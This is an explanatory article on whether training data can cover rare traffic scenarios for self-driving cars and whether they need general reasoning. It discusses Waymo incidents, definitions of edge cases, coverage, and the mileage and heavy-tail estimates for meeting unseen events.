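# Rare Driving Scenarios: Can Training Data Cover Them, and Do Self-Driving Cars Need General Reasoning?

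## What are rare driving scenarios, and how do driving systems learn?

A self-driving car uses an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions without a human driver supervising. Driver-assistance features such as lane-keeping are not ADSs, because a person must supervise them. In October 2026, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*) and was selling more than 500,000 rides a week in 15 US cities. *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (Huxiu, 2026), the source of the ride figure, also reports more than 4,000 robotaxis (driverless taxis) in China, whose operators include Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, and 319 Tesla Cybercabs registered in Texas.

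Driving systems learn mostly from recorded and simulated driving. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology to carmakers, points out in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) that most recorded driving is routine, with cars following lanes, stopping at lights and moving with predictable traffic. A rare driving scenario is a traffic situation with few or no examples in the recordings. One example is a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball.

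### One junction, three jobs

Suppose a car is about to turn left at a junction in a country that drives on the right. The light is green, a van is coming the other way, and a woman with a pushchair stands at the kerb of the street the car will enter.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) sets out the standard account, in which perception software first uses sensor data to detect and classify objects, mark where the car can drive, and estimate where everything is and how fast it is moving. Here it should detect a green light, a van 40 metres away travelling at 30 miles an hour, and a pedestrian standing still. Prediction software then forecasts the next several seconds. The van will probably continue straight and arrive in about three seconds, and the pedestrian may step out or wait. Planning software uses these forecasts to choose a path and a speed. In this case, the plan is to edge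 forward, let the van pass, and turn only once it is clear what the pedestrian is doing. A control layer converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

Errors in one stage carry over to the next. If perception classifies the woman as a post, prediction will treat her as stationary, and the planner will steer the car through the place where she is about to be.

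In a modular design, separate pieces of software do the three jobs and pass each other results in a fixed format, such as a box around each object with a speed attached. Engineers can then debug, improve or replace one piece without touching the others. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), notes that passing results this way discards sensor information. A box with a speed attached, for example, does not record that the woman is looking at her phone. The survey also notes that a perception module may be optimized for detection scores that have little to do with good planning.

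An end-to-end model is one trained network that turns sensor input into a driving path. The earliest ones mapped a camera image straight to a steering angle. Current ones often keep internal representations of objects, maps and free space. Guan and colleagues argue that they are still end-to-end because every part is trained to improve the final plan, whereas a modular system trains each part for its own task.

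Tesla's and Waymo's systems are more alike than the companies' marketing suggests. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* disputes the common picture of Waymo's system as a collection of handwritten rules. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned numerical codes and train together end to end, while also producing explicit lists of objects and road features. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk, since even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, because a shortcut would help its newer rivals most.

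### What the training methods take from data

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent ways to train an end-to-end model.

Imitation learning trains a network to copy human drivers. Each training example pairs what the sensors recorded at some moment with what the driver did next, and training adjusts the network until its output is close to the driver's action. Drivers at the same junction may turn left or go straight depending on their route, so developers also give the network the route command.

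Imitation learning has a known weakness, which Guan and colleagues describe. A model that strays slightly from what a human would have done puts the car in a position that human drivers seldom get into. The recordings contain few examples of how to recover from there, so the model's next action is worse, and the errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. One remedy, used in a system called ChauffeurNet, was to add artificially disturbed examples to the training data so that the model also learned to recover. Imitation learning therefore lacks enough examples even on an ordinary street, as soon as the car is half a metre out of place. The shortage is likely to be worse near a crash, because competent drivers avoid the situations that would teach a model how to escape one.

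In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a scoring rule rewards progress and penalises collisions. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. No human has to demonstrate the right answer, but people still have to write the scoring rule and build a simulator in which other road users behave believably. Developers have built some of these simulators from recorded driving and maps, so the limits of the recordings carry over. Guan and colleagues find reinforcement learning less common than imitation in end-to-end driving, and judge it most useful as an addition, for interacting with other traffic and recovering from the model's own errors.

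### The vocabulary of the unfamiliar

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to drive itself. It can be very narrow. Until January 2026, Mercedes-Benz sold a system that took over only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 40 miles an hour. A narrow domain excludes many rare situations, such as those involving snow or roundabouts, but a person can still get out of a car and walk between the lanes in a traffic jam.

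The long tail is the large number of kinds of driving situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Koopman (2018), an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about three decades, illustrated it with two hypothetical cases in slides for a NASA workshop. In both, a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. In the first case, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. The car meets each kind about ten times in a billion miles of testing, and with luck engineers fix them all. In the second case, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. The car then meets only about 1% of the kinds in a billion miles, and fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million. The two cars look equally safe when testing starts, but only the second has a long-tail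 problem. Koopman's slide suggested, with a question mark, that real roads are like the second case.

The self-driving industry commonly calls a rare or unusual situation an "edge case", but the term has no settled definition. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) reports a proposal to use "edge case" for a single condition at its extreme and "corner case" for a rare combination of individually normal conditions. It finds, however, that the literature mostly uses the terms interchangeably.

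A more useful disagreement is about what rarity is measured against. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, measures it against the training data. High-visibility vests are common at roadworks, but they are an edge case for a car whose training avoided construction zones. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, express the same idea as a formula: a new sensor reading x with correct label y is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training set. They point out that an earlier classification listed traffic jams as an anomaly, although some cars on sale drove themselves only in traffic jams. Under their definition, a situation stops being a corner case when developers add it to the training data.

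Koopman goes further and holds that any mistake a car makes without an equipment fault shows, by definition, that it met an edge case. This is too broad, because it makes "edge cases cause the failures" true whatever happens and groups mishandling a school bus, which is a common sight, with meeting a disco ball. The definition by training data is sound without this addition.

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data a model was trained on, so the model's measured accuracy no longer predicts how well it will perform. Koopman gives the example of a model trained on dry and wet roads. A damp road lies between the two clusters of data, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as dry or wet. A frozen road lies far outside both clusters. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish an unknown object in an otherwise familiar image from a change to the whole image, such as fog over a street of familiar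 objects.

Out-of-distribution and rare are different properties. Rain is common, but it is out-of-distribution for a car that has only driven in sunshine. A rare event can occur in the same traffic that developers sampled and still be missing from their sample. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studies a million tickets will probably never see the grand prize, even though it belongs to the same lottery as the small prizes.

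### Rare, recombined and new

People often say "the car had never seen that before" about three different predicaments.

Some rare situations appear in recorded driving data. For example, a large fleet will have filmed many partly hidden pedestrians. The developer has to find those clips and get the model to learn from them. Mobileye calls failures in such situations reproducible and aims its data-mining tools at them.

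Other situations combine familiar parts in a new way. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign on a pole, with a person's hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains stop signs, poles and people, but the car also needs to understand what their arrangement means. Mobileye calls the most extreme combinations black swans and says they are practically unrepeatable, so systems can't realistically be trained on them.

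Some situations involve things that are missing from every recording. Electric scooters were an example when they first appeared on the streets. A sign Koopman has seen at naval air stations, which tells drivers to stop for crossing jet fighters, is another example for nearly any car.

Which category a scenario belongs to depends partly on the model. Schmidt and colleagues observe that a familiar object in an odd place is like an unknown object for a model that relies on location, but poses no difficulty for other models. Similarly, an early scooter rider could count as a new kind of road user or as a standing person moving at the speed of a bicycle, and a model that had learned the second description was better prepared.

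### Two meanings of coverage

When a developer says that its data cover a situation, it may mean that the model has trained on examples of it or that tests have shown the system to be safe there. A car can train on a thousand clips of roadworks and still fail in them, or generalise well enough to pass a test in a situation absent from its training. Tests also need clips that the model hasn't trained on, because success on a training clip may only show that the model memorised it.

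*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) defines coverage as the degree to which scenarios observed in real-world data cover an operational design domain. It separates checking whether the collected scenarios include every relevant aspect of the domain from checking whether they include everything relevant in the driving data. A database could fully pass the second check and still lack scenarios that did not occur during recording.

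Both meanings also depend on what counts as the same situation. Researchers describe scenarios at several levels of detail, which *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) traces through the literature. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "the car ahead brakes." A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a speed between 20 and 70 miles an hour and a gap between 10 and 60 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a speed of 43 miles an hour and a gap of 18 metres. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that these levels amount to coarser and finer ways of dividing the same space of possibilities.

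Whether data covers the scenarios a car may face can depend on how finely those scenarios are described. A test car will meet "Lead vehicle braking", a category in *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), on its first morning of driving. Adding ten yes-or-no tags (wet or dry, day or night, lorry or not) splits that category into 1,024 scenario classes, or groups of situations that share the same description. Twenty tags give more than a million classes, most of which will be empty. There is no agreed rule for when to stop adding tags. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that found that existing methods for choosing test cases offer no systematic way to tell when coverage is meaningful.

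So a claim to have covered 99% of situations is meaningless without the description used to classify them. A description can also be too coarse to separate situations that require different driving. "Person beside a stop sign" looks like a class with many examples, but it includes both pedestrians and road workers.

### The two questions

Can training data cover the long tail, in either sense of coverage, when scenarios are described in enough detail to matter? If not, is general reasoning the remedy? General reasoning here means using broad knowledge of how the world works and how people behave to work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, without an example to copy.

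Olson thinks that training data cannot cover rare scenarios and that self-driving cars need general reasoning. He told Tech Brew that collecting edge cases fails because there are so many that new ones never stop appearing, whereas a sixteen-year-old who has just finished driving lessons can reason through situations she has never encountered. Mobileye considers more data necessary but insufficient, and favors identifying recurring failures and training specifically against them. Koopman doubts that training will solve the problem in the foreseeable future, and he also doubts machine common sense. He points to a practical solution already in use, which is to let the car request help from human staff.

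## How do rare and unfamiliar traffic situations arise?

Many unfamiliar situations contain only familiar things. In autumn 2024 a lorry hit a Waymo car in Phoenix, in a driveway next to one of the company's depots. In ABC15's *What happens when a Waymo gets confused?*, Shabani Kwizera, a lorry driver who uses the loading dock there, said that lorries stop in the middle of the driveway so their drivers can check the traffic, then swing right. He said the Waymo came up from behind on the right, in the blind spot, whereas human drivers leave a lorry room to turn. Any large set of recordings contains lorries, driveways and right turns, so if his account is correct, the car misinterpreted a combination of familiar things.

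The number of possible traffic scenes grows quickly with the number of factors that describe them. Suppose a street scene has ten factors, among them the weather, the light, the road layout and what the nearest pedestrian is doing, and each can take five values. That gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible scenes, and an eleventh such factor raises the total to almost 49 million. If each factor also takes its usual value 80% of the time, independently of the others, then all ten are usual in only about 11% of scenes (0.8¹⁰), and the other 89% have at least one unusual factor.

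Ten factors with five possible values each can combine into about ten million scenes, but a developer does not have to film them all, because most of the oddities make no difference to the driving. If the factors never affected one another, a model could learn the fifty values separately. If they interact only in pairs, there are 1,125 pairs of values to learn, and if they interact in threes, there are 15,000 triples. The difficulty depends on how many factors must coincide before the right action changes. In one collision, a Waymo followed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

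### Flood water in San Antonio

Weather can make a well-recorded road unfamiliar within minutes. On the night of 20 April 2026, heavy rain flooded a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. An empty Waymo car drove into the water, which swept it into Salado Creek. Waymo had been selling rides in the city only since February, but its cars had encountered floods before. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports that high water had caught another Waymo car in San Antonio about two weeks earlier, and that cars with passengers had become stuck in floods in Phoenix.

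Waymo recalled the software on all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. It reported the defect to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). According to the report, a car on a higher-speed road "may slow but not stop" when it detects "a potentially untraversable flooded lane". The San Antonio car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

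So perception worked at least in part, because the system flagged water that it might be unable to cross. But slowing down was the wrong decision, since it is a reasonable response to a puddle but not to a flood that can carry a car away. Prediction may have failed too, if the software underestimated what the water would do to the car, but the filing's space for the cause of the defect is blank. The restriction to higher-speed roads could mean that the planner was weighing the flood against the danger of stopping in fast traffic, but that is a guess.

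Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the cars' operational design domain (the conditions in which they are approved to drive), excluding more of the conditions in which they might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. The remedy did not change how a car would respond if it encountered one.

NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, notes that the final remedy was still under development and requires the company to describe it in an amended report. No such report seems to be public. According to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), by the time Waymo reopened to San Antonio riders in September, it had improved the cars' ability to detect flood water and adjust their navigation, and had made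 its weather alerts react faster. These software changes may effectively be the final remedy.

A storm in Atlanta on 20 May exposed a weakness in the interim remedy. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the streets flooded before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory. One car needed recovery and the water delayed "a handful" of others. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in a Waymo that got stuck three times. First it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a Waymo employee had to reverse it out. Then it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, at a flooded stretch under a bridge, it took the right lane, where the water was deeper, while cars in the left lane were getting through fairly easily.

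At Knudsen's second stop, the system seems not to have detected the water, unlike in the San Antonio case. At the third, a human driver could have judged the depth of the water in the left lane from the cars there, and would probably have followed them. A system can miss that clue even if it detects both the water and the cars.

Forecasts are even less useful for keeping cars away from damaged infrastructure. The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. In San Francisco on 18 November, water spouted from manhole covers and flooded two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record) states that Waymo had tracked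 the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and that it paused the whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. By stopping, the car stayed out of the water, as the San Antonio car should have, but it left other drivers almost no way past.

### Fireworks and crowds on the Fourth of July

People do things on the road that no traffic rule describes. On 4 July 2026, Rose Peterson and her fiancé were taking a Waymo back to their hotel in San Francisco. When the car stopped at a junction, a man ran into the road, put down a firework and lit it. The car drove over the firework as it exploded. Peterson said the car smelled as if it were on fire but kept going until it stalled at another junction. Her account is in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times article carried by The Star in August 2026. A company spokesperson said in a statement reproduced by Underscore SF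 that a second Waymo, with nobody inside, caught fire after driving over a small firework on Connecticut Street.

A passenger who filmed her car driving over fireworks that night said it did not appear to slow down or react, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Waymo Robotaxis Face New Scrutiny After Fourth of July Incidents* (2026). It would have looked the same to her whether the car failed to see the firework, failed to predict the explosion, or decided to drive on regardless. Only someone with the car's logs could tell which happened. In Peterson's case, a failure of prediction is the most plausible explanation. A small object on the road is usually litter, which cars drive over all the time, but the man's behaviour marked this one as dangerous before anything exploded.

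More than 100,000 people had come to the waterfront to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and as they tried to leave, Waymos blocked junctions and held some drivers up for more than three hours. The Star reported that Waymo had prepared for the evening by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreeing to restrict where riders could hail its cars, and having a team ready to take manual control of stuck ones. Even so, reports of stalled cars reached the centre more than two hours before the show began at 9.30 p.m. Several cars ran out of battery, and tow trucks could not get through the traffic to them.

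More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show, and the mayor complained that the gridlock trapped city shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp said that "a number of factors" caused the trouble and that the company's cars "contributed to congestion".

The flat batteries probably had little to do with perception, since a car in gridlock can identify everything around it correctly and still have nowhere to go. The fleet's operators had to predict how long cars would stand in traffic and how much charge they would need, and then decide how many to keep in the area. Koopman made a similar distinction after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. He told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure"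 because the company could not help so many cars at once.

That diagnosis explains only part of the evening's problems. The mayor wrote that Waymos were already struggling with the growing numbers of cars and pedestrians before the fireworks began, which suggests the driving software also had difficulty with the crowd. It is unclear from the public accounts how much each cause contributed.

### When the rules and the streets change

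A change in the law can make recorded examples wrong even when there are plenty of them, whereas in the cases so far there were too few. If a city bans right turns on red, every earlier clip of a driver correctly making one shows what is now an offence. The scene is as common as before, and only the correct response has changed. Schmidt and colleagues' definition of a corner case allows for this, because it concerns the probability of a scene together with its correct label.

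Regulators can also change which situations a fleet encounters, even when the traffic itself stays the same. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped using freeways throughout the United States, as Claims Journal reports. Trips that had used a freeway then had to take ordinary streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians.

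Roadworks are a common example of a change in street design. They close lanes and redirect traffic for a few days or weeks, so the road no longer matches older recordings or maps. They can also make a car's priorities conflict. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones, attributes the fault to cars that wrongly put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

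New kinds of vehicles also create unfamiliar situations, as electric scooters once did. Robotaxis themselves have created situations that did not exist before.

### The fleet creates its own situations

Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told a public hearing in March 2026 that Waymos sometimes travel in a long line, and that when the leading car is confused, the others "turn into paperweights" and block the road. Cars that run the same software can all get confused by the same thing in the same way, which seldom happens with human drivers. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, counted more than 1,500 Waymos that stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes during the December power cut.

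Recordings of human driving cannot contain a queue of stalled robotaxis, however many miles they cover. Developers can learn about such queues from simulation or from their own fleets, but a small fleet will rarely produce one, and the queues become more common as the fleet grows.

People also behave differently around cars that have no driver. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that drew on police reports, lawsuits and city complaints. Some of the police reports describe suspects leaving in a Waymo after alleged thefts. Waymo's staff have also asked for welfare checks on passengers who did not get out, and responders have sometimes found them drunk and asleep on the back seat. With no driver to wake a sleeping passenger, a robotaxi can be left standing in the street and staff may have to call the police.

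### More incidents, but perhaps fewer per mile

Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 in August 2026, according to The Star. By November it had reached 4,488, the number of vehicles recalled that month (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If each car drove as far in August 2026 as in early 2025, the fleet was covering almost six times as many miles, and incidents per mile would have had to fall by more than 80% to keep the total number of incidents from rising.

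The number of strange incidents can therefore rise even as the software improves. In late 2024, Waymo was providing 150,000 paid trips a week, covering a million miles. By August 2026 it was providing about 500,000 a week, which would be about 3.3 million miles if the average trip was as long as before. If, for illustration, there were 10 strange incidents a week in 2024 and 20 a week in 2026, the count would have doubled while the rate fell from 10 per million miles to about 6.

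Karp told the New York Times that the rate of edge cases was decreasing as the company expanded. That may well be true, but Karp gave no figures, and the available figures measure other things. Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, pointed to its record of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure excludes incidents without a crash, such as a car blocking a junction for two hours. Waymo also told CNN that it had cut its own emergency calls about passengers by more than half, but this shows a trend for only one kind of problem. The company issued three recalls between December 2025 and August 2026, compared with three in the previous 22 months. Recalls grew more slowly than the fleet, but one recall can cover a single incident or hundreds of them.

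To show that the rate is falling, Waymo would have to define "edge case" in advance and publish the number of cases alongside the miles driven. The count would have to include cases the cars did not notice. Koopman argues that cars often fail to recognise that they are in trouble and therefore do not ask for help, so requests for help would undercount the worst failures. Rider complaints and reports from police and fire crews could supply some of the missing cases.

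The figures would also need to be broken down by city, road type and weather. Otherwise, the average could fall because the company had expanded into quieter places, even if its cars were doing no better in San Francisco. Someone would have to decide whether to count the Fourth of July as one case or several dozen.

A fall in the number of blocked fire engines per mile driven would be good evidence that the software is improving, but it would reassure a fire chief less. The total number of blocked engines in a city is that rate multiplied by the miles driven, so it can still rise if mileage grows faster than the rate falls.

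### Rare in the world or rare in the data?

Matthew Raifman, who heads autonomous-vehicle and policy research at the University of California, Berkeley, told the New York Times that Waymo's failures were foreseeable, since it is normal for tens of thousands of people to gather for a marathon or a festival on a weekend in a big city. He said some so-called edge cases are edge cases for autonomous vehicles, "but not necessarily edge cases for ...".

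In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, the regulator NHTSA (2026) described driverless cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". The letter includes no count of incidents, so we can't tell from it how often the cars fail. But Morrison is right that emergency scenes are not rare, because a large city's fire crews go out every day, even though a single driver may go months without passing a fire.

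Situations that are common or predictable in the world can still be rare in a developer's data. The Fourth of July happens every year on a known date, but it makes up less than 0.3% of a year's recordings. Heavy rain is ordinary in San Antonio, but a company that arrived in February had little local experience of it by April. The exact sequence of events involving the man with the firework is probably closer to being rare both in the world and in the data, although illegal fireworks on that night are not.

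Raifman's objection affects the choice between data and general reasoning, because developers can collect examples of a situation that is common in the world and rare only in the data. This favours the targeted approach that Mobileye recommends. Many of the failures in this record seem to involve such situations. The objection is weaker for situations that are common only under a broad description. Emergency scenes are common as a class, but two scenes can differ in where the hoses lie, which lane is open and who is directing traffic, and those details determine what the car should do.

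Operating limits can also keep a common situation rare in the data. When Waymo takes its cars off the road before a storm to keep them and the people around them safe, it loses the recordings they would have made. The company can collect some of the missing data by sending out cars with trained staff on board, as it did in San Antonio while the service there was closed to riders.

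## How much driving would it take to meet every situation?

A developer can record a rare event by sending cars out until they meet one. The distance they must cover depends on how often the event occurs, not on how well a model would learn from the recording.

Suppose an event occurs on average r times per mile, and each mile is an independent chance of meeting it. The probability of driving n miles without meeting it is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very close to e^(−rn). To be 95% sure of meeting the event at least once, a fleet must drive far enough for that probability to fall to 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

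n ≈ 3/r

An event that occurs once in 10 million miles therefore takes about 30 million miles of driving to meet. Driving 10 million miles would give a 63% chance of meeting it, and a 99% chance would take 46 million. At 3.3 million miles a week, the estimate given earlier for Waymo's paid trips in August 2026, a fleet covers 30 million miles in about nine weeks.

Waymo's public safety data list 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Waymo's total was above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). By the 3/r rule, 300 million miles are enough to meet an event that occurs once in 100 million miles. Tesla said in December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles, which is enough for an event that occurs once in 3.3 million miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10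 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not say whether this includes supervised driving. The distinction doesn't matter for collecting recordings, because the cameras record the same traffic with or without a human supervisor. Driverless mileage therefore understates how much traffic a developer has recorded.

The assumption that miles are independent and interchangeable is more of a problem. A fleet that drives 30 million miles between January and March will meet no Fourth of July crowds, and a storm that floods one street usually floods others on the same night. Some events also happen in only one city. Up to June, Waymo had driven 92.1 million miles in Phoenix but only 8.6 million in Atlanta. The Phoenix miles are enough to meet a local event that occurs once in 31 million miles, but the Atlanta miles are enough only if the event occurs about once in 2.9 million.

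Meeting every kind of event of a given rarity also takes more driving than meeting one particular kind. If there are 100 kinds of event and each occurs once in 100 million miles, a fleet that drives 300 million miles will probably miss about five of them. To be 95% sure of meeting all 100, it would have to drive about 760 million miles. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the coupon collector's problem to motorway recordings. It adds one imaginary category, with a chosen probability, to the known ones and calculates how many scenarios a dataset needs for every category to have probably appeared. A dataset of that size should contain every category more common than the imaginary one. This is a sensible way to state what a dataset covers, but the calculation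 allows for only one unknown category. If there are a hundred, the dataset has to be larger, and the developer does not know how many there are.

### The same sum as a safety test

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used this kind of sum for the opposite purpose. They asked how far driverless cars would have to go without killing anyone to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Their formula is

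n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the desired confidence and R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. If failures occur r times per mile and r is small, ln(R) is very close to −r, so at 95% confidence the formula again gives 3/r. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would be a 95% chance of at least one death over that distance, so a record with no deaths is good evidence that they are less deadly.

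Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to reach 275 million. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now passed that distance, but it is enough only if there are no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo's safety page counts deaths together with serious injuries, so its headline figures do not show which requirement applies.

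The 1.09 benchmark is also a poor match for a robotaxi because it covers every kind of motor vehicle, including motorcycles, whose death rate Kalra and Paddock put at about 20 times the overall rate. Excluding motorcycles would lower the benchmark and increase the required distance. And the formula assumes that one unchanging system drove all the miles, whereas Waymo has revised its software many times over the course of its driving.

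Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, and be involved in about 96 deaths, before its rate could be estimated to within 20%. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that estimating a small probability p to a relative accuracy ε takes at least about 1/(pε²) random samples. The rule also applies inside a simulator that generates traffic at random, where miles are cheaper and safer but just as many are needed.

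A December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything engineers knew about a car before it went on the road. Its author and colleagues instead calculated how much driving adds to developers' existing confidence. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it equals the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be about 96% sure of the lower rate. Reaching that confidence takes much less driving than RAND requires, but only if the initial 90% was justified, which is disputed for rare situations.

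### Estimating what is still unseen

The 3/r rule requires a developer to know how often an event occurs, which it can't know for a kind of event that nobody has thought of. A method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing gets round this by estimating the total probability of everything unseen from the log itself. The chance that the next event will be of an unseen kind is approximately

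(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events seen)

This is because each event in a log of unusual events can be treated as the next one a developer meets after seeing all the others. It would be new to that developer exactly when it is the only one of its kind in the log. The share of such events in the log is therefore a fair estimate of how often the next event will be new.

Suppose a developer has logged 10,000 unusual events and 1,200 of them are the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 1,200/10,000, or 12%. If the fleet meets an unusual event every 10,000 miles and drives 3.3 million miles a week, it will meet about 330 of them in the next week, and about 40 of those will be of kinds missing from the log.

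The estimate gives the combined probability of the unseen kinds, but little information about how many there are. Any kind that made up more than about 3 in 10,000 unusual events would probably have appeared in the log already, so the missing 12% must consist of at least several hundred kinds, and could consist of millions. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous they are, since a disco ball and a collapsing bridge count equally.

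### What a heavy tail does

How quickly the unseen share shrinks depends on how probability is spread among the kinds of situations. If there are 100 equally common kinds, the kinds not yet seen account for about 37% of the probability after 100 events and less than 0.01% after 1,000.

With a heavy tail, it doesn't. Number the kinds from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that the i-th has probability c/iᵇ, where c is a constant and b is greater than 1. A smaller b means a heavier tail. After N events, a kind has probably appeared if its probability is above about 1/N. The boundary is at kind number m, where c/mᵇ = 1/N, so m = (cN)^(1/b). The unseen share is roughly the sum of all the probabilities beyond m. Replacing that sum with an integral gives

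unseen share ≈ c × m^(−(b−1)) / (b − 1)

and substituting for m shows that the unseen share is proportional to N^(−(b−1)/b).

| b | Fall in unseen share with ten times the data | Data needed to halve the unseen share | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 37% | 32 times as much | 100,000 times as much |
| 1.5 | 54% | 8 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
| 2 | 68% | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |

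If b is 1.25, the developer with 10,000 logged events and an unseen share of 12% would still have about 7.6% unseen after 100,000 events. Reaching 1.2% would take a billion events, compared with a million if b is 2. So whether collecting more data is a workable plan depends heavily on b.

A developer could estimate b from its own log. Under this formula, the number of kinds seen, K, grows in proportion to N^(1/b), so each further event adds K/(bN) new kinds on average. Good and Turing's method estimates the same quantity as the number of kinds seen once, divided by N. Setting the two equal shows that b is about the total number of kinds seen divided by the number seen once. With the developer's 1,200 one-off kinds, b would be about 1.25 if the log held 1,500 kinds in total, and about 2 if it held 2,400.

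There is little public evidence on the real value of b. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, wrote that the long tail had no clear definition and that they knew of no analysis of its properties. They illustrate the problem with a curve of development cost, which rises as events become rarer. Its reference points include the rate at which existing self-driving cars disengaged, about once in 50,000 miles in California's 2021 reports, and the rate of deaths in human driving, about one in 100 million miles. The value of b depends on how many different kinds of event there are at each level of rarity, which these points don't show.

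### Koopman's argument against driving, failing and fixing

Many engineers improve a system by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the fault and driving on. In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argued that a heavy tail of surprises could make this "drive/fail/fix" approach impossible. Each fix removes one kind of surprise, but if every remaining kind is extremely rare, this barely changes how often the car meets one.

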